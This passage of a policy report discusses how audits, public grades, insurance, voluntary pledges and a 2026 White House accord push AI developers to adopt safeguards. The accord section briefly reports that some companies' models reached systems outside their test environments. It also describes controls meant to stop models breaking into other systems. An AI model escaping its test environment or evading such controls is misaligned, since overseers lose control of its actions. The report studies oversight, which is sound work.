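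Some states have begun to require or regulate outside checks. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Illinois requires safety audits and California has passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress was also considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent evaluation. Audits could address the weakness in Ontario's reports if auditors test the safeguards rather than only reading the company's paperwork.

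### Public grades

A company that gets a poor grade in a published rating might lose customers, recruits or political goodwill, even though the rating carries no fine. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, grades leading developers about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected public evidence and survey answers on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

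Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The average was about 1.3 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The companies did worst on plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's existence, where none scored above a D+.

It is hard to tell whether the grades influence companies. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but legal deadlines gave it another reason to publish it. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the same period, so its mediocre grade in the previous edition evidently did not lead it to improve.

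The index is also an imperfect measure of adoption. It covers some techniques directly, such as watermarking and defences against retraining a model to remove its safeguards. Many of its other indicators concern policies and disclosure, where a company can raise its score by writing more. Companies also earn marks for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so part of the grade reflects agreement with the institute. The overall grade would not show a customer whether a developer's filter had become weaker since last year.

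### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can turn a rare future loss into a yearly premium. The filter in the earlier example reduced the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3% to 1%, and the company would bear only $300 million of the damage. If the company insured itself for that $300 million, a fair premium would be $9 million without the filter and $3 million with it. The $6 million saving would still be less than the filter's $10 million cost. But if a law made the company insure the full $2 billion, the filter would cut the premium from $60 million to $20 million, saving $40 million.

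This works only if the insurer can tell whether the filter is running properly. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium either way, and the insured company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer will pay for an accident (a problem economists call moral hazard).

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. To reduce losses, insurers can inspect a company, set premiums according to its risk, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover it until it meets a safety standard. They also sometimes fund safety research and share what they learn from one customer with others, which would help a technique spread.

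Insurers have a mixed record on safety. Some have enforced safety codes and encouraged companies to buy safer equipment. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good where other pressures are weakest. A company that sells a faulty product already loses business when customers are unhappy. It faces less market pressure to prevent a catastrophe that would mainly harm outsiders, and it may be unable to pay for the damage. AI developers are in this position, and they also face strong competition and may be too optimistic about rare disasters.

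Trout does not expect suitable insurance to appear by itself, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophic losses. The article recommends a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only, and encouraging the main developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Each developer would then lose money if another had an accident, so it would want the insurer to inspect its rivals strictly. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, because that insurer would have little reason to be strict with its parent.

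American nuclear power companies have a mutual insurer that considers an industry body's safety ratings when setting premiums. This is a useful precedent, but AI models change much faster than nuclear plants, so an insurer would have to reassess an AI developer several times a year, with few past accidents to base its prices on. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the conclusion, though the company did not fund the research.

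### How well companies have kept their pledges

A pledge discourages a company from dropping a safeguard only if people notice and care when the company breaks it. The voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House starting in July 2023 provide a test. Apple signed a year later, bringing the number of companies to 16, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*.

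*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did especially badly on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

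These scores may understate what the companies did, because a company with good security might prefer not to describe it. But a pledge that outsiders cannot check puts little pressure on a company, even one that is keeping it. The scores can also overstate adoption, because a company can disclose work on a tool long before customers get it, as OpenAI did with its text watermark.

A second set of pledges concerned safety frameworks, also called frontier safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

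The policies differed most on the promises that would be expensive to keep. All twelve described safeguards for models in use and some form of accountability. Only eight specified when the company would stop developing a model, and seven included a commitment to try to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. METR counted only what the policies contained, not whether companies followed them.

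Competition has since weakened some of the strictest promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all among METR's eight, had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Some, including Anthropic in February 2026, had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. A company loses much more by pausing than by publishing a test report, so a pledge to pause needs stronger enforcement to last.

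### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon had joined the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

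The accord asks each company for four layers of protection. Internal controls would monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems. An internal team would make sure the controls worked and fix any problems. An independent outside auditor would also check the controls, and an independent board committee would receive reports from both the team and the auditor.

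The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on the dates below, listed in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX took part because it now owns xAI.

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
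| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The last item is the weakest because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

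All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". It contains no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The December agreement did not set a deadline for the auditors' work.

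A company could therefore meet every deadline by hiring a lenient auditor and writing weak standards. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors, who might or might not count as auditors under the accord. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, so the accord does not ensure that other developers learn which controls worked.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Common standards could reduce their fear of losing customers to less careful rivals, but Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, just after the last deadline, and could use the report to propose firmer rules.

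### Should governments require a technique early?

When a promising safety method spreads slowly, an impatient public may demand regulation. Leape's *The Checklist Conundrum* describes this pattern in medicine, where governments turned to mandates because hospitals were slow to copy one another's successes.

The main argument against an early mandate is that it can make everyone use an immature method. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work. A rule could also become outdated quickly. Within about a year of the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, a new design needed only a small fraction of the extra computing. If a law had required the original design, developers would have had to keep paying for its extra computing and would have had less reason to look for a better one.

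A mandate that applies to everyone at once also makes it harder to find out whether the method works. Once nearly every hospital in Ontario had a checklist, researchers could not compare similar hospitals with and without one. They could only compare each hospital before and after it adopted the checklist.

Supporters of mandates can reply that a government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm, a point Bengio and colleagues also make. The slow spread of text watermarking suggests that developers may never adopt a technique voluntarily if it mostly benefits others.

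A law could also require a developer to stop a certain share of attacks in an independent test, while keeping wrongful refusals below a limit, and let the company choose the method. The regulator could raise the standard as techniques improved. Developers might then design their filters to pass the test, so the testers would have to keep changing their attacks. SB 53 and the EU code leave companies even more freedom. These rules are therefore less likely to lock companies into a poor technique, but easier to satisfy with a weak one, as carmakers planned to do with automatic belts that owners could detach.

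Governments can keep a comparison group by staggering the start of a mandate. The Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist one department at a time, in random order, so the departments still waiting showed what would have happened without it. Because there are only a few large AI developers, a regulator would do better to stagger a safeguard within each company, for example by assigning it at random to some internal projects or customer groups first. If the early results were poor, the regulator could change the rule before it applied to everyone.

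People who choose a technique are more likely to use it properly than people who are required to use it. The hospitals that completed South Carolina's programme had leaders who wanted the checklist and were willing to train their teams. Analysis of flight data also became normal at large American airlines without a mandate, once legal protections had removed their main reason for holding back. But both groups benefited from what they adopted, the hospitals through safer patients and the airlines through cheaper maintenance. A developer that gains little from a safeguard has no such reason to volunteer. If a law requires the safeguard, inspectors will have to keep testing how well it works for as long as the law applies.
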